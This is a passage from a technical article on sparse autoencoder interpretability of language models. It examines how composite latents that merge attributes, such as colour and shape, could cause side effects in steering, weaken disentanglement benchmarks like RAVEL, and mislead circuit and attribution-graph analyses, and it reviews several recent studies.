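Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing a range because one direction can have different effects at different steering strengths. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, with a latent whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of 500, it took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A composite latent could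 behave like this, but so could any direction pushed far enough outside its normal range.

### Detecting a property and changing it

A composite latent can detect an attribute well and still be a poor way to change it. If 90% of red objects are squares, a "red square" latent detects 90% of red objects with no false positives, but half the squared length of its decoder direction is shape. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for cases where the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for steering it. They cite several reports of this and note that a probe can pick up correlations that have no causal role. However, the mechanism they propose is duplicated features, which is different from composition.

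Their example is a model layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one. If *t*ᵢ is the activation for token *i*, the layer turns it into

*t*ᵢ′ = *t*ᵢ + *A t*ᵢ₋₁

where *A* is a matrix that moves the copied information into different directions. If *v* is the direction for toxic content, the new activation can contain *v*, for a toxic current word, and *Av*, for a toxic previous word. A probe trained on many tokens might learn *v* + *Av*. Another probe, trained only on the last token of each prompt, where that token is a harmless function word, might learn *Av* alone. Both could predict toxicity well.

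Someone who wants less toxic output might then subtract *Av*. But later layers may weight the current word more heavily. If they weight *v* three times as heavily as *Av*, and both are present at strength 1, subtracting *Av* removes only a quarter of the toxic signal. The best intervention would subtract both, in proportions that have to be found by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative but plausible given how transformers work.

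Steering along a composite latent's direction changes too much because that direction carries several concepts, and cancelling the unwanted part requires another latent. When one concept is duplicated across several directions, steering along just one of them changes too little, so steering requires a weighted sum of them. Duplication also inflates any count of concepts.

SAEs also separate detection from control by design. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator, and a latent can be good at one and poor at the other. One latent in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) fires strongly on the word "primary", but steering with it at high strength made the model just repeat "school", as if completing a phrase.

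*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the strength of latents' association with a task to the effect of steering with them. For the latents with the largest association, the typical association coefficient was 130 to 400 times the steering effect. Between 21% and 50% of the effects had the opposite sign from the coefficient, and at 50% the association predicts the direction of the effect no better than chance.

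In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on the model's activations separated real from invented names perfectly. One SAE latent fired on 88% of the invented names and on none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to fifty times didn't make the model decline to answer more often. A direction for detecting invented names had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that produced refusals.

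That low similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Two directions that both detected invented names almost perfectly had a cosine similarity of only 0.11, and Galeone and colleagues found that cosine similarity doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Recognising an invented name is also different from declining to answer, so the two may well have different directions. Galeone and colleagues attribute the failure to a mechanism that copies the name from the question and overwhelms the signal that it is invented. This explanation involves neither duplicated nor composite features.

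## How large are the side effects measured in language models?

Based on the worked example, steering with a composite latent should change two attributes at once. To measure how often this happens in a language model, researchers have to check both the attribute they meant to change and the one that should stay the same. A few experiments do this, but none separates composite latents from other kinds, so the side effects they report could have several causes.

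### Changing a city's continent but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring these side effects. It covers 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude, along with smaller sets of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The basic test is a swap called an interchange intervention. The researchers run the language model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of the latents that they think carry the continent. They then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite the same latents with the Tokyo values. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", those latents do carry the continent. The researchers make the same swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". An answer of "Japanese" would mean that the latents carry language too.

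The Cause score is the percentage of prompts about the target attribute where the answer changes to Tokyo's value. The Iso score is the percentage of prompts about other attributes where the answer keeps Paris's value. The final score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, then used a linear classifier to pick the latents that predicted each attribute. They mainly compared this method with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace of the activation directly from interventions with known correct answers. A multi-task version of DAS also trains the subspace so that intervening on it leaves the other attributes unchanged. The table gives each method's score at its best layer.

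| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE outperformed the crude baseline of swapping the whole representation, but it scored 11.5 points below multi-task DAS on new entities and 18.8 points below it on new prompts.

An average score near 50 can come from an intervention that does nothing (Cause near 0, Iso near 100) or from one that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect (Cause near 100, Iso near 0). The SAE's results, slightly below 50, could therefore come from latents that change too much, latents that change too little, or a mixture. Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5, which implies that roughly a fifth of its answers fitted neither entity.

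Composite latents could produce such a score. In the worked example's composite dictionary, all four latents help to predict colour, so a classifier would select all four, and swapping them would replace the shape along with the colour. But the SAE in this experiment also had a more basic handicap, because the intervention passes the activation through the encoder and decoder, and the model loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Huang and colleagues warn about this problem, which the other methods in the comparison don't have. The selection rule also affects the score, because including more latents generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

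Composite latents can't explain all of the side effects, because some occur with supervised methods that don't use SAE latents. When DAS, one of these methods, learned a subspace for a city's continent, swapping that subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task training removed most of this overlap but couldn't separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs.

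The model may store the two attributes together, or its later layers may compute one from the other. For example, a country determines its continent, so if an intervention changes the country the model represents for Paris to Japan, "Asia" is a sensible answer to a question about the continent, but the benchmark counts it as a side effect. Iso also varies by layer. For the country subspace of multi-task DAS, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An SAE at an early layer could therefore score worse than one at a later layer even if both dictionaries were equally well factored.

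Later benchmarks kept the cities but used fewer attributes. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) uses only country and continent, for 40 cities where GPT-2 small knows both. Pairing the cities gives 1,600 swaps for each attribute. Separating these two attributes is demanding because a city's country determines its continent. *MIB* (2025), a general benchmark for interpretability methods, adds language as a third attribute and balances the prompts so that half of them ask about the attribute being intervened on. An intervention that does nothing is then correct on about half of the prompts, so the baseline for accuracy on this test is also about 50%, not zero.

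### Names and positions in GPT-2 small

A low score on cities doesn't show how well any dictionary could have done. To address this, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAE latents with a dictionary they built by hand in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*.

The task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and whether the recipient is named first or second. Earlier work had identified 26 attention heads involved in the task, which are parts of the network that move information between tokens.

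Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for "the recipient is Mary" by averaging a head's activations over prompts with that recipient and subtracting the average over all prompts. They changed the recipient by subtracting Mary's direction and adding another name's. They counted an edit as correct if the model predicted the same next word as it did when they instead inserted the activation from a real prompt with the new name.

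To edit an activation with an SAE, they removed one latent and added another, choosing the pair that brought the activation closest to the one from the real prompt. SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the handmade dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. These SAEs were trained only on sentences of this one type. An L1 SAE trained on ordinary web text did even worse than the L1 SAE trained on these sentences.

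A composite dictionary could pass this test while separating nothing. With 216 names, there are about 93,000 combinations of the three attributes. If every combination had its own latent, exchanging one latent for another would make any edit perfectly, but it would also rewrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. For a latent with firing strength *f* and decoder direction *v*, this share is

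*f*·*v*·(x̂ − d) / ‖x̂ − d‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and d the decoder offset. Suppose the edit turns a red square into a red circle. The factored dictionary removes "square", which has a share of ½. The composite dictionary removes "red square", with a share of 1. Both edits give exactly *r* + *c*, so only the size of the edit distinguishes them. The TopK SAEs remained competitive when Makelov and colleagues considered size and accuracy together, which is evidence against heavy composition in those dictionaries.

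The procedure also favours SAEs because it takes the new latent from an activation that already contains the desired result. Someone steering with a labelled latent doesn't have that activation. In a stricter version, Makelov and colleagues chose latents by how closely their firing matched the relevant name or position. This method did not do much worse with task-specific SAEs, but with SAEs trained on web text, they had to change many latents to get a noticeable effect.

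They also built a composite dictionary by hand. Instead of separate directions for names and positions, it has one direction for each combination, such as "recipient Mary, in first place". The two handmade dictionaries reconstructed the activations almost identically, with one accounting for 91% to 100% of the variance in the other's reconstructions when averaged by type of head. This is possible because each merged direction can be the name's direction plus half of the position's. The recipient and the repeated name each supply one half, and the halves add up to the position's full direction.

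Replacing "Mary, in first place" with "Alice, in first place" changes only the name because the shared position cancels, just as subtracting "blue square" from "red square" cancels the shape. Changing only the position is harder because both merged directions must be removed. Makelov and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried did as well as the separate attributes or worse. Merging two attributes therefore need not ruin an edit if someone knows which latents form a matching pair.

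The trained SAEs divided the task quite differently from either handmade dictionary. One attention head used both the recipient's name and the repeated name. The SAEs found a reasonable match for up to 85% of the recipients but at most 10% of the repeated names, across a wide range of settings with up to 8,192 latents. The recipient directions were only slightly longer than the repeated-name directions, but when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more latents for repeated names appeared.

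In the same head, the SAEs split the position, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious common meaning. In a toy model with unlimited data from two clusters, an SAE with 1,000 latents can reach a lower loss than one with two, so this splitting is not simply a result of too little training data.

Makelov and colleagues thought that the trained dictionaries looked most like a code in which each latent covers a small group of names that overlaps with other latents' groups. One latent fired for any of 23 names, including Elijah, Emily and Andrew, so it is polysemantic, not composite. Some latents combined a name with a position, like the composite in the worked example. An edit that goes wrong in these dictionaries could therefore involve a composite latent, a polysemantic one, or no suitable latent at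 all.

In another of their experiments, the SAE edits were too weak. Makelov and colleagues gave a small model trained on children's stories text in which a child loved an animal and a sport. They edited the animal and checked whether the model ranked the new animal above five others and still ranked the right sport above eight others. With handmade directions, the new animal came first in 73% of cases, and accuracy on the sport fell from 85.5% to 82.8%, a side effect of under three percentage points. TopK SAEs trained on the same stories as the model also left the sport almost unchanged, but even changing eight latents didn't achieve the full effect on the animal. Swapping latents that combine an animal and a sport would instead tend to affect both strongly.

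### Strong steering and joint suppression

These tests replace one value with another that occurs naturally. Most steering instead adds a direction at a chosen strength, and adding too much of any direction can disrupt a model.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent for AI disclaimers in Qwen3-1.7B and found that adding its direction at a strength of 1,000 completely removed disclaimers from the model's answers about its identity, the opposite of what its label suggests. On Gemma-2-2B-it, subtracting a similar latent at a strength of 200 replaced disclaimers with text in the voice of a collective "we". The text remained coherent by all their measures. They conclude that such a label describes the contexts in which a latent fires, not what it causes.

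A composite direction or excessive strength could explain this result, as with the philosopher's voice at a strength of 500. The average activation in the Qwen prompts had a length of about 1,577, so adding 1,000 is a very large change, and later layers may respond nonlinearly to it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not break down the direction to see which explanation is right.

Their experiment on suppressing several latents fits composition less well. They suppressed three latents from Qwen, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers, and wonder. Suppressing one at a time left unrelated tasks intact, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup or instructions for changing a tyre. Suppressing all three at a strength of 500 turned the instructions into sentences full of placeholder words. If each latent had contained recipe content as an unwanted component, suppressing it alone should have done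 some damage. It seems more likely that the three directions share a function and can substitute for one another.

Three suppressions also push the activation further than one. To check whether distance alone was responsible, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added random directions that changed the activation's length and angle as much as joint suppression did. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 completions with joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The choice of direction mattered, though 72 completions from a handful of prompts are too few to estimate how much. The random directions still reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third.

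Some published measurements of side effects are probably too low because common checks, which search for repeated phrases and answers of unusual length, can miss degenerate text. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, these checks detected none even though vocabulary variety had dropped to a third of normal.

### Neighbouring directions and discovery scores

Composites that share an attribute have similar decoder directions, so a latent's neighbours might give some warning of side effects. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbours predict a related quantity, the strength needed to steer. For each latent, the researchers looked for the lowest strength that raised a model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

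Latents in crowded regions needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 for 73 latents in Gemma-2-9B-it and −0.29 at the same layer of the 2B model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest correlation was −0.27, using only the nearest neighbour. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with one latent also pushes the activation along its neighbours' directions, so the effects add up if those neighbours also promote refusal.

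By this reasoning, composites should be easy to steer with, partly because of their unintended content. But latents for closely related kinds of refusal would also be neighbours, and pushing all of them would be useful. The explanation has another gap. A neighbouring latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, not a part of the model, so its direction matters only if later layers respond to it. Khan and colleagues measured only refusals and left side effects to future work, so a latent that also made the model refuse harmless questions would look like a success in their data.

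The method used to find a latent can also mislead researchers about its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports a large gap between association and steering effect. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation much less. The researchers picked this example afterwards, so the systematic results are stronger evidence. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's probability in only 17% to 35% of cases, while a prediction from the model's gradient was correct in 91% to 97%.

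The gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in any direction, but a probe can learn only from differences between prompts. Each group of test prompts in this study had at most eleven members, so the differences between them spanned at most ten dimensions. Almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions. This would be a problem even for a perfectly factored dictionary, but composites can make it worse because a latent may predict one attribute while its direction also changes another.

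The gradient could also help find side effects. The study applies it to the probability of the correct answer. Applying it to a question about another attribute, such as Turkey's capital, would take little compute and give an estimate of how much an intervention disturbs that attribute.

### Better labels and better selection

Poor results with SAE latents can also come from choosing the wrong ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents were better for steering. They measured interpretability with a test from the SAEBench suite (2025), in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict where the latent fires. They measured steering with AxBench (2025), in which a language model rates each answer for the presence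 of the target concept, instruction following and fluency.

The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. For two of these SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly affected the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over an earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen similarly summarise SAEBench as finding that gains on proxy metrics did not translate into practical performance.

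Composition might contribute to the weak correlation, since a "red square" latent can have an accurate description and still add an unwanted square when used to steer towards red. But the correlation would also be weak if many interpretable latents had little influence on the output, and the success of the new selection method supports that explanation.

*Steering LLMs?*, from May 2026, also improves the choice of latents and argues that earlier AxBench results understated how well SAEs perform. It matches Gemma 2 latents to tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. It drops latents that have little effect on the output and tunes the steering strength for each remaining one, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. The selected latents came close to LoRA, a standard lightweight fine-tuning method. They still did worse than asking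 for the concept in the prompt, so the title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines doesn't hold for prompting.

The matching step may have unintentionally filtered out some composites. It uses a version of the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most examples of a tag and on little else. Suppose the tag is "red" and there are ten equally common shapes. A "red square" latent fires only on red objects, but on just 10% of them, which gives an ordinary F1 score of 0.18. If 90% of red objects are squares, the score is 0.95 and the composite passes. This kind of selection should therefore be better at removing composites of independent attributes than composites of correlated ones. The improvement could equally come from more accurate labels or better steering strengths.

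AxBench scores can't show how large the side effects are. If someone steers towards red and the model writes fluent text about a red square that follows the instruction, the answer can still receive full marks.

### An experiment to isolate composites

None of these studies shows what share of the side effects comes from composite latents. Makelov and colleagues get closest with their handmade dictionaries, but trained SAEs don't come with matching pairs and correct labels.

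A direct test would need two attributes that the model can represent separately. Language and continent are good candidates, because Huang and colleagues found that supervised methods could disentangle them. Real cities can also fill a complete grid:

| | Europe | South America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Madrid | Lima | Malabo |
| Portuguese | Lisbon | São Paulo | Luanda |
| English | London | Georgetown | Lagos |

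A latent that fires on Lima, Bogotá and other Spanish-speaking cities in South America, but not on cities with any other combination of language and continent, would be a candidate composite. Researchers could steer with it to change a city's continent to South America and count how often the language also changes to Spanish. They would then repeat the test after subtracting the Spanish component from the latent's decoder direction and, as a control, after subtracting a random component of the same length instead. They would also steer with a supervised direction for South America alone.

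All of these directions would have to change the continent equally often, since otherwise a weaker intervention would seem to have fewer side effects only because it was weaker. Suppose the original latent changed the language in 40% of cases, the corrected one in 15% and the supervised direction in 10%. If the random subtraction made no difference, the Spanish component would account for 25 of the 40 percentage points. The 10 points seen even with the supervised direction would reflect how the model itself links the two attributes, or how it responds to steering of that strength. The other 5 could come from further directions mixed into the latent.

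Researchers would need the grid of cities because steering alone can't distinguish a composite latent from a polysemantic one with the same decoder direction. They would also need to repeat the comparison at several steering strengths, because the 25 points might shrink or grow once later layers stop responding in proportion to the steering.

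## How do composites distort a circuit diagram?

Researchers steer a model by changing a latent and observing the output. In circuit analysis, they also trace the steps in between and draw them as a graph, with latents as nodes and causal links as edges. When one node stands for two attributes, its edges become ambiguous, because each edge may depend on only one attribute.

### How researchers build a circuit

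Most methods start from attribution, an estimate of how much one unit contributed to another. Suppose a later unit responds to the activation *x* with the inner product *w*·*x*. A latent that fires at strength *f* with decoder direction *v* then contributes *f*·(*v*·*w*). If the unit responds nonlinearly, researchers use its gradient in place of *w*, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes.

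In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build one graph for a whole task, such as continuing "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". They measure the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and estimate how far this measure would move if a latent's value in the singular sentence were replaced with its value from the plural one. Testing every latent directly would take too long, so they multiply the difference between the two values by the measure's gradient, averaged over ten points between them. They average each latent's estimated effect over many sentence pairs and delete latents whose average falls below a threshold. They prune edges the same way. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the graph as an error node.

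To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues fix every node outside it at its average value and measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains. With latents as nodes, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on grammar tasks in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. With neurons as nodes, it took around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to reach half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because their circuits also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry a lot of information.

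Each of Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs covers a single prompt. They first build a replacement model, in which a transcoder stands in for parts of the network. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for such graphs, computes the direct effect of each active latent, error node and input token on every other latent and on the output. Users can then fix latents at chosen values and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

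### A colour link that looks like a shape link

For example, a later unit might read only the colour red, so that *w* = *r*. On a red square, the factored "red" latent contributes *r*·*r* = 1 and the "square" latent contributes nothing. In the composite dictionary, "red square" contributes √2·(*r* + *s*)/√2·*r* = 1. The amount is correct, but a graph for this prompt has a single edge into the unit, from a node labelled "red square", so a reader would conclude that the unit responds to red squares.

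Ablation seems to confirm this, because setting "red square" to zero drops the unit from 1 to 0. The mistake only shows up on another prompt. On a red circle, the unit still responds at 1, but the edge now comes from "red circle".

Averaging over many prompts, as Marks and colleagues do, leads to different mistakes. With ten equally common shapes, each red composite fires on a tenth of the red objects, so its average contribution to the unit is 0.1. A pruning threshold of 0.2 deletes all ten edges, although it would have kept the edge from a "red" latent. If 90% of red objects are squares, the same threshold keeps "red square" and deletes the other nine:

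| Average contribution on red objects | Ten equally common shapes | 90% squares |
|---|---|---|
| "red" (factored dictionary) | 1 | 1 |
| "red square" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each of the other nine red composites | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Composites left after pruning at 0.2 | none | "red square" |
| Faithfulness of what is left | 0 | 0.9 |

For the last row, performance is the unit's average response to red objects minus its average response to blue ones. When pruning has deleted everything, the faithfulness test reveals the problem. The researcher can lower the threshold to 0.05, which gives ten edges instead of one but also keeps any other latent whose average effect is between 0.05 and 0.2.

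The skewed case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. The circuit is small and has a faithfulness of 0.9, but it shows a unit for red as a unit for red squares. Its score would stay the same on any test set with the same proportion of squares, and would drop to zero on one made up only of circles.

### Two paths through one node

Now suppose that the model has one output for colour and another for shape, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. The text says "crimson box". The word "crimson" writes *r* into the activation, and "box" writes *s*. In the factored dictionary, the graph has two separate paths:

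- "crimson" → "red" → colour output
- "box" → "square" → shape output

In the composite dictionary, both words feed "red square", and "red square" feeds both outputs. The encoder receives √2 from each word and subtracts an offset of √2 from the total, so the latent fires at √2. It then contributes 1 to the colour output and 1 to the shape output. Multiplying along the edges from "crimson" through this latent to the shape output gives √2·(1/√2) = 1, the same as from "box". The graph therefore contains a path from a colour word to a shape output, although the model has no such path.

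A researcher might use this path to predict that replacing "crimson" with "navy" changes the shape output by −1, from 1 to 0, so that the model no longer represents the shape. But "blue square" fires in place of "red square", and the shape output stays at 1. The prediction is wrong because an attribution graph usually contains only the latents that were active on the original prompt, and "blue square" wasn't. A factored graph also leaves out "blue", but it makes no false prediction about shape.

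*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies this fixed selection of latents but does not consider composites. With TopK SAEs, a small change in the activation can push one latent out of the top k and let another in. On five public pairs of SAEs for neighbouring layers, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's "margin graph" adds the predicted changes to the scores of all latents, active or not, and then picks the top k again. In Pythia-70M, this lowered the median error in the predicted firing strengths from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

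In the "navy" case, the margin graph would give exactly the right answer, because it accounts for "blue square" starting to fire, which also supplies the shape. So the harm from a composite node is partly due to how the graph is computed. Li's error measure wouldn't distinguish composites from other latents, though. If "navy" replaces "crimson", an ordinary graph predicts which latent stops firing but misses the one that starts, so the error is 0.71 with either dictionary.

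Better predictions of the latents also didn't lead to better predictions of the model's behavior. When Li put the predicted firing strengths back into the model, the margin graph predicted the model's choice of verb form less accurately than the ordinary graph did. The latents that entered and left added up to a larger change in the activation than the model had made.

### A step hidden inside a node

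Some models really do combine colour and shape. Suppose a later unit computes

*u* = max(0, *r*·x + *s*·x − 1)

which is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else in the example. With the factored dictionary, the graph has edges from "red" and "square", each contributing 1, and the unit's offset of −1 means that neither is enough alone. A reader can see where the model combines the two attributes and how.

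With the composite dictionary, the graph has one edge, from "red square" to *u*, with a contribution of 2. The combining step has moved into the latent's encoder, which also adds two inner products and subtracts an offset. That encoder is part of the SAE, and the model never performs its calculation at that layer. The graph therefore places the combining step earlier than the model does, and makes it look as though the model had already recognised a red square and was just passing the result to *u*.

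The same graph would be correct for a model that had computed the combination earlier and stored it as a separate direction *q*. Ablating the latent removes everything it writes, so it can't distinguish the two models, but subtracting *r* alone from the activation can. This subtraction makes the later unit fall from 1 to 0 if the unit combines colour and shape, and leaves it unchanged if it reads *q*.

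### The same activations in two different models

Researchers at Apollo Research argued in 2025 that this ambiguity is unavoidable for any method that breaks down the activations of one layer in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe the data compactly, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. In one of their examples, a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will instead learn the four combinations of colour and shape.

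Suppose two models have identical activations at some layer, the *r* + *s*, *r* + *c*, *b* + *s* and *b* + *c* from the example. In the first model, the next layer has a unit for each colour and a unit for each shape. In the second, it has only units like *u*, one for each combination. The factored dictionary describes what the first model uses, and the composite dictionary describes what the second uses. But an SAE is trained on the same data in both cases, so it can't produce a different dictionary for each model, and its description will be wrong for at least one of them.

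The Apollo researchers call it cheating to build a preference for factored dictionaries into the training, because nobody knows in advance which form the model uses, or that it contains a grid of two colours and two shapes.

One proposal is that a model's own features could be the ones that make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. This criterion distinguishes a model with units for single attributes from one with units for combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, the single-attribute units need 20 edges from a factored dictionary and 200 from a composite one. The 100 combination units need two edges each from the factored dictionary, or 200 in total, but only 100 from the composite dictionary if one counts just the edges present when a unit fires. However, researchers can apply this criterion only if they know what later layers do, so they need methods that also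 use a network's weights or several of its layers.

In a later discussion, the Apollo researchers said they don't expect SAEs to find only composites. If several colours and several shapes are active at once, a dictionary with one latent for every active pair is less sparse than a factored one. With three of each, nine pair latents would fire, compared with six single ones. (A composite dictionary could use fewer if the strengths happened to match, since three pairs can cover three colours and three shapes.) They argue that the sparser description, whether composite or factored, may not be the one the model uses. They also agreed with a reader that ordinary transcoders have similar problems, so the argument also applies to the replacement models behind attribution graphs.

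### Adding up the red composites

One reader objected that a dictionary can still be useful if it contains the right concepts in the wrong combinations, because the model's structure can be worked out from what happens downstream. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would also apply to plain neurons, since they represent the activation perfectly and every feature of the model is some combination of them. In their view, the whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out the right combinations from the downstream computation.

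The reader then objected more strongly that "red" and "red square" are both translations into human language, since a model doesn't work in those terms. And because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, their combined attributions to later units should give the same result as the attribution of "red". On this view, the graph might be less convenient, but it wouldn't misrepresent anything.

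The arithmetic supports this for the unit that reads red. With ten equally common shapes, ten contributions of 0.1 add up to 1, the same as for a single "red" latent. But the researcher has to add them up before pruning, because pruning removes all ten.

The total is also complete only if the dictionary has a latent for every red composite. If it has none for red triangles, the total is at most 0.9, and the rest ends up in the error node or in latents with no obvious connection to red. A "red triangle" latent can also be missing from the total because of absorption, where an even more specific latent has taken its place.

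Summing the contributions of the red composites gives the wrong effect of red on units that read shape, even with a complete dictionary. "Red square" contributes 1 to a unit for squares. Averaged over red objects of ten equally common shapes, the red composites contribute 0.1 to this unit, whereas a true "red" latent would contribute nothing. The blue composites also contribute 0.1, so a researcher can cancel the error by subtracting the blue sum from the red one, but only if squares are equally common among red and blue objects. If 90% of red objects and 10% of blue ones are squares, a difference of 0.8 remains, and red seems to promote squares. The researcher then has to compare red and blue separately for each shape.

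A single prompt can't separate the total for all red composites from the total for all square composites. On a red square, both totals consist of the same single term, the one for the red-square composite. Telling them apart requires prompts with red circles and blue squares.

Finally, the researcher needs to know which latents belong together. A hundred composites, one for each pairing of ten colours with ten shapes, can be sorted into ten groups by colour or ten groups by shape. A researcher who knows both groupings already has most of the information a factored dictionary would have provided.

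The composite dictionary therefore does contain what the reader's objection says it does, but a graph drawn from it shows less than the objection assumes. In practice, researchers build circuits from one prompt or a narrow set of prompts, and they usually prune the graph before grouping its nodes.

### Grouping latents in real circuits

Researchers already group latents, mostly by hand. Marks and colleagues studied sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. Their circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, and each accounted for 21% of the model's performance. They summarised these circuits in a few labelled groups, including latents that detect the number of a noun, latents that detect the start and end of a clause, and latents that promote a singular or plural verb.

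Latents in attribution graphs also need to be grouped. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* says that sorting latents into "supernodes" by hand takes a lot of time, and uses a language model to group them by their descriptions instead. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* notes that even short prompts can produce graphs with thousands of nodes. It groups latents by how they respond to a small set of prompts about chosen concepts. This is closer to what the colour-and-shape example requires, because a prompt with a red circle would show that a "red square" latent doesn't fire on red circles.

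The need to group latents in a circuit diagram is only weak evidence that they are composites. Ten latents for the plural might each combine "plural" with something else, but they could also represent subtypes of one category or the same concept at ten different layers.

One result from Marks and colleagues does resemble the pruning problem. They found that nodes in early layers usually handle specific words. The test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit, so the early part of the circuit didn't apply to them. The researchers therefore left out the first third of the circuit when they measured faithfulness. If "girls", "teachers" and "managers" have separate latents, each latent combines a plural with a particular noun, and a circuit found with some nouns will lack the latents for others. However, a language model receives each token as a single vector, so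 near the input these latents may simply match the model's own representations.

Another experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on the case of two paths through one node. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender, profession or both. On a balanced set with all four combinations of gender and profession, the Pythia-70M classifier's answers matched the person's profession in 61.9% of cases and their gender in 87.4%. They drew a circuit of 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. Agreement with profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

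If most of the gender latents had been composites such as "female nurse", removing them would also have removed information about profession. There is little sign of this in Pythia-70M, where even a classifier trained on the balanced set reached only 93.0%. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised agreement with profession only to 76.0%, against 95.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining the classifier on the original biographies, with the latents still set to zero, closed the gap. So the removed latents did carry useful information about profession, but the rest of the activation held enough to compensate. The test would not detect a composite that the researchers had labelled as a profession and kept.

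Two-step questions provide a rough check on whether composites hide intermediate steps. On a task about capitals that requires the model to go through an intermediate fact, the automated grouping in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* found a supernode for that fact in 97 of 100 prompts. If composites had absorbed the intermediate step, there would have been no such supernode to find. But researchers already expected this step, so the result is little evidence about steps that nobody thought to look for.

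### Modules of latents that fire together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) group latents without computing attributions. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by a few examples. In each layer, they kept the latents that were among the five strongest at any token. They then linked latents in neighbouring layers if their firing strengths across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining latents formed separate clusters, or modules.

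Some of these modules behaved like a factored dictionary. When the researchers suppressed the China module and amplified the one for Nigeria, a question about China's capital produced "Abuja". Suppressing the module for capitals and amplifying the one for languages produced "Chinese". Changing both at once also worked in most cases:

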